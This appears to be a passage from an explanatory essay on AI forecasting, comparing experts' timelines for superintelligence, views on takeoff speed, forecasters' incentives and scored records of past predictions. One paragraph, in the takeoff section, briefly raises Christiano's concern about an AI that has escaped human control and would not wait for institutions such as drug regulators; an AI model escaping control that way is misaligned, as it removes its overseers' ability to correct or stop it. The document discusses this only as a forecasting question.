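Part of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different milestones. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast in late November. According to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Quoting only that date would make him sound like a firm sceptic, even though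 he sees a substantial chance of a much earlier change that would upset almost every human plan.

The two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is odds of one to one, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. A few strong results in a year could provide that evidence.

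In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three claims that are often made together: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed. Someone can think each claim is likely but all three together are unlikely. For example, if the first has a 70% chance of being true, the second has a 70% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 60% chance if both are, the chance that all three are true is about 29%.

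Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he would reject Huang's announcement that AGI has already arrived. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, but it can't be his video editor. He holds both views because he thinks AI needs to become very good at only one job, AI research, for everything else to follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast this narrower milestone in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), giving a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human help.

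### Is AI research more like mathematics or more like management?

The deepest disagreement is about whether success in fields with checkable answers will carry over to AI research. At Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, where checking a prediction may require an experiment. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with good questions.

Patel begins with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities. He also thinks they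 matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly because it helps them understand things. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and they are happy to use one that nobody fully understands.

Patel gives the transformer as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks it could have been invented two years earlier, because many people had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. An AI that patiently combined ideas from neighbouring fields might find many such inventions. But the transformer has only a slight advantage in small models, so the AI would also have needed enough computing power and judgement to try it at a larger scale. The example supports Patel's view of how ideas are found, but also his critics' view of how researchers learn which ideas are good.

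In a reply to Patel on X, Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a number that a system can't cheat. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as a model's loss on text it wasn't trained on. He said others could be how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

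Wu also raised the problem of data. Patel had evidence on this from a study he funded, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's point well for pretraining, but less well for the later stages of training. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies pay specialists such as bankers to design realistic tasks for those stages and decide what counts as doing them well.

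Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that leading AI agents attempted open-ended research and that expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers. If Patel is right, that result should be temporary. The three researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and few other experiments could do as much to change minds on both sides. If reviewers began to accept the papers, one of the main reasons for doubting an early takeoff would be gone. Several more years of rejections, while AI's proofs kept improving, would suggest that the gap is real.

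Patel also relies on figures that companies have published about themselves. OpenAI reported that the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The figures show that researchers hand over far more work than they used to, but they don't measure how much faster important discoveries come, because a researcher can spend seven times as much on agents and get much less than seven times the benefit.

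### How fast would the world change?

People who agree on when AI will match human experts can still disagree about how fast the world will change afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this is now the main disagreement between people who worry about extinction and people who don't. Many of those who don't worry expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

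She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone whose estimate is two expects ten years' worth of progress in the next five years, which would feel like a good period for technology, while someone whose estimate is thirty expects 150 years' worth.

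Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would give a low answer, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that "normal" was not meant to belittle AI, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly than software, and that this will determine the pace of change.

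The "missing quadrant" in their title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI company leaders take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and believe that slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The three want more people to take both seriously.

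Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an enthusiast who says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic who answers that clinical trials take years. For a drug that takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designed it overnight would cut the total from ten years to eight, so the sceptic is largely right. If simulations and better regulation also halved the testing time, the total would be four years. Kapoor and colleagues think the useful work is finding out whether testing can be shortened this way.

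This makes their view more compatible with Christiano's forecast than it first appears. Superintelligence could exist in a laboratory in 2027 while hospitals looked much the same in 2032. The two views differ on whether a superintelligence would wait for institutions to adapt. Drug trials limit a company that obeys the regulator, but they would do little to limit an AI that had escaped human control, which is what Christiano fears. An argument from slow adoption can't establish how likely such an escape is.

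Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who also studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, goes further in playing down the milestone. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He did not call the idea absurd, but he said that far-fetched discussion does harm when it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI. That is an argument for discussing other things, and it doesn't imply any date for superhuman AI.

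### Money, reputation and company

Almost everyone in the table has something at stake. Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has been preparing to sell shares to the public, so evidence that its progress is accelerating is worth money to them, as invertedpassion points out. Hassabis and Legg work for Google. LeCun has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which gains if investors believe language models are a dead end. Marcus has his bet and his reputation as a critic at stake. Patel and Mowshowitz depend on audiences interested in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan introduced the missing quadrant when they announced their new non-profit, STABL, which they place in that quadrant.

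The forecasts don't always match these interests. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants OpenAI to stop improving its algorithms for now, which would hurt the company if its rivals carried on. He says he speaks only for himself. A warning that could hurt the speaker's own side deserves more weight than one that helps to sell shares. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that talk of AI killing everyone is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If he is right, marketing is a poor explanation for why Amodei and Altman talk that way. LeCun's explanation is that Amodei is "deluded" and that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, but neither charge is evidence about how quickly AI is improving.

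Company leaders have better information than outsiders because they see models months before release. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that these leaders' recent predictions had been only a little too optimistic, so it would be a mistake to ignore their forecasts just because they own shares in their companies.

Social pressure may distort forecasts more than money does. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of AI in San Francisco amplifies any worry about the technology. He recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. He says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious before they saw thousands of AI agents working productively around them. The agents are real, so his account doesn't show that the staff are wrong. But it does mean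 that ten alarmed researchers who share offices, friends and podcasts provide much less than ten independent pieces of evidence, as do ten sceptics who read each other's newsletters.

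## How accurate past forecasts have been

Forecasters who influence each other could all be wrong in the same direction. Comparing their earlier forecasts with what happened is one way to check.

The founders of AI research were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. These researchers had seen computers prove theorems in logic and solve well-defined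 puzzles, and assumed that computers would soon handle less well-defined tasks too.

Sceptics about technology have made the opposite mistake. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and a MIRI colleague, gives this example.

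### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

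| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so one such surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless. But the experts had thought the medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so someone who trusted both groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts' view of AI by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results raises that to about 65 to 1. This calculation assumes the results are independent, but all four came from language models improving faster than expected. If they count as one surprise, the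 ratio is only about 3 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 for superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

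Newer forecasts, from LEAP's survey, started to look too low within three weeks. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd, who had forecast 6 hours, judged in October that his forecast was on track. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, but that figure is for 50% success, so it can't show whether the forecasts were too low.

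Uncertainty in the measurement could also change the score. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen METR's time horizons by 28–47%. If the same correction applies at 80% success, the May figure becomes 4.0 to 4.6 hours, and AI had already beaten the experts' forecast for December.

### Todd's scores for 18 months of progress

In October 2026 Todd compared predictions made since early 2025 with what had happened. The predictions came from company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters, the public and Todd himself. He had made his own in a March 2025 essay and, starting that August, as a member of LEAP.

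| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
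| AI solves an open mathematical problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most people about both tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, though that score counts only one quarter's questions.

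The forecast of 2054 was the median of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, and it was about 28 years too late. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, was also badly wrong. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

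He gives two reasons for his own errors. He had thought that the faster progress since 2024 might slow towards the older trend, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He had also misread low scores. A score that doubles every six months might rise from 2% to 4% in the first half-year, which looks like a small gain, but it would reach 32% after two years. Extending the first half-year in a straight line would give a forecast of only 10%.

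### Two forecasters grade themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their unusually detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, by measuring how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. If AI takes 16 months to reach a level that the scenario has it reaching in 12, the pace is 75%. In February they put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, and in July, with more data, at about 75%. The scenario's qualitative predictions, such as personal assistants that few people would use much, were mostly on schedule.

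The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting every prediction equally, which they thought was worse, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For time horizons, the pace was 104% when measured against a central path from their original model, but 66% against the path they had published, which contained a mistake.

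*AI 2027* had AI progressing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the pace has varied. In February, its authors found that AI was speeding up software research less than in the scenario. By November, as Mowshowitz noted, METR's estimate for Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

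In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, she wrote that she had been much too conservative and now expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks, but it shows how a single noisy measurement can make a reasonable forecast look badly wrong.

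In August she scored ten other predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). For each of five subjects she had named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance:

| Subject | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
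| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: possible by the end of the year |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

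Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the tally is less clear. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they come evenly. AI had clearly managed two, probably a third and arguably a fourth. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She used AI models to help decide which milestones had been met, and they gave conflicting answers about the birthday party milestone.

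### Right about the test, wrong about the world

The survey of 421 people recruited mainly by the newsletter AI Digest also asked them to forecast AI's test scores and its effects on the world at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
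| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on three of the five tests, but they were less accurate about how much people would pay for AI or worry about it. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted.

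Forecasters have often expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it has. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were mistaken. Even if AI had matched radiologists at reading scans by 2021, hospitals could have used it to read more scans with the same doctors.

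AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's among four failures out of five settled predictions. The other three failures were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only successful prediction was the one about the Olympiad medal. But a missed deadline doesn't always mean a large error. By Todd's rule, a leader's forecast for the end of 2025 might come true during 2026, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

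Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Employment matters more to most people than a benchmark score, though the score was harder to predict. Someone who correctly expected 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026 would still have been wrong to expect mass unemployment as a result.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, published in 2023 by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain this. The vaguest possible forecast would score zero for accuracy. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for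 similar Metaculus questions on all subjects, which suggests that AI was harder to predict than most subjects.

The gap between models' test scores and their performance at work hasn't closed since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores of any model on its capability index.

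### How much the scores should count

Judging a forecast before its deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. In May 2026 METR could show that LEAP's forecast for December was probably too low, but nobody could show that a forecast of 50 hours was too high until December had passed. Both of Cotra's reviews and much of Todd's came before the deadlines, so they could identify forecasts that were too slow earlier than ones that were too fast. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite problem because it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and the ones with near deadlines settle first, so bold claims about the next year or two dominate its failures.

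Some forecasts that were too fast get little attention because they were made only informally. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly good arguments that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and AI seems to have passed eight hours about six months after that date.

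Correcting forecasts of human-level AI by the size of past errors gives an answer that depends almost entirely on which error one picks. LEAP's experts gave 2050, then 24 years away, as their median date for agreeing that AGI exists, if they ever do.

| If the experts are wrong by the same factor as | Corrected date |
|---|---|
| AI researchers on open mathematical problems (about 30 years became less than two) | 2027 |
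| Cotra on her 2026 milestones (30–50% faster) | 2042 to 2044 |
| *AI 2027* on progress in 2025 (75% of the pace) | 2058 |

None of these corrections is sound, because agreement about AGI depends on work in every non-physical occupation and on people's willingness to use the term. The first correction also takes its factor from mathematics, where progress has been fastest.

Accurate short-term forecasters also disagree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved and their views of the dangers facing humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about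 how closely those scores relate to human-level AI. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagreed in roughly this way.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are better evidence of bias, since a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Metaculus forecasters predicted in 2021 that the first general AI would arrive in 2049, then predicted 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. But since February 2025 the median has moved later and then back, so the bias may have gone.

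The record gives some guidance on forecasting next year's test scores. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The tournament's results don't show who is good at deciding what level on a chart would count as human-level AI.

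The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Metaculus's median forecast is that the first AI to pass its harder set of tests will arrive in April of that year. If that is right, people will have to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust before most of them can be scored.
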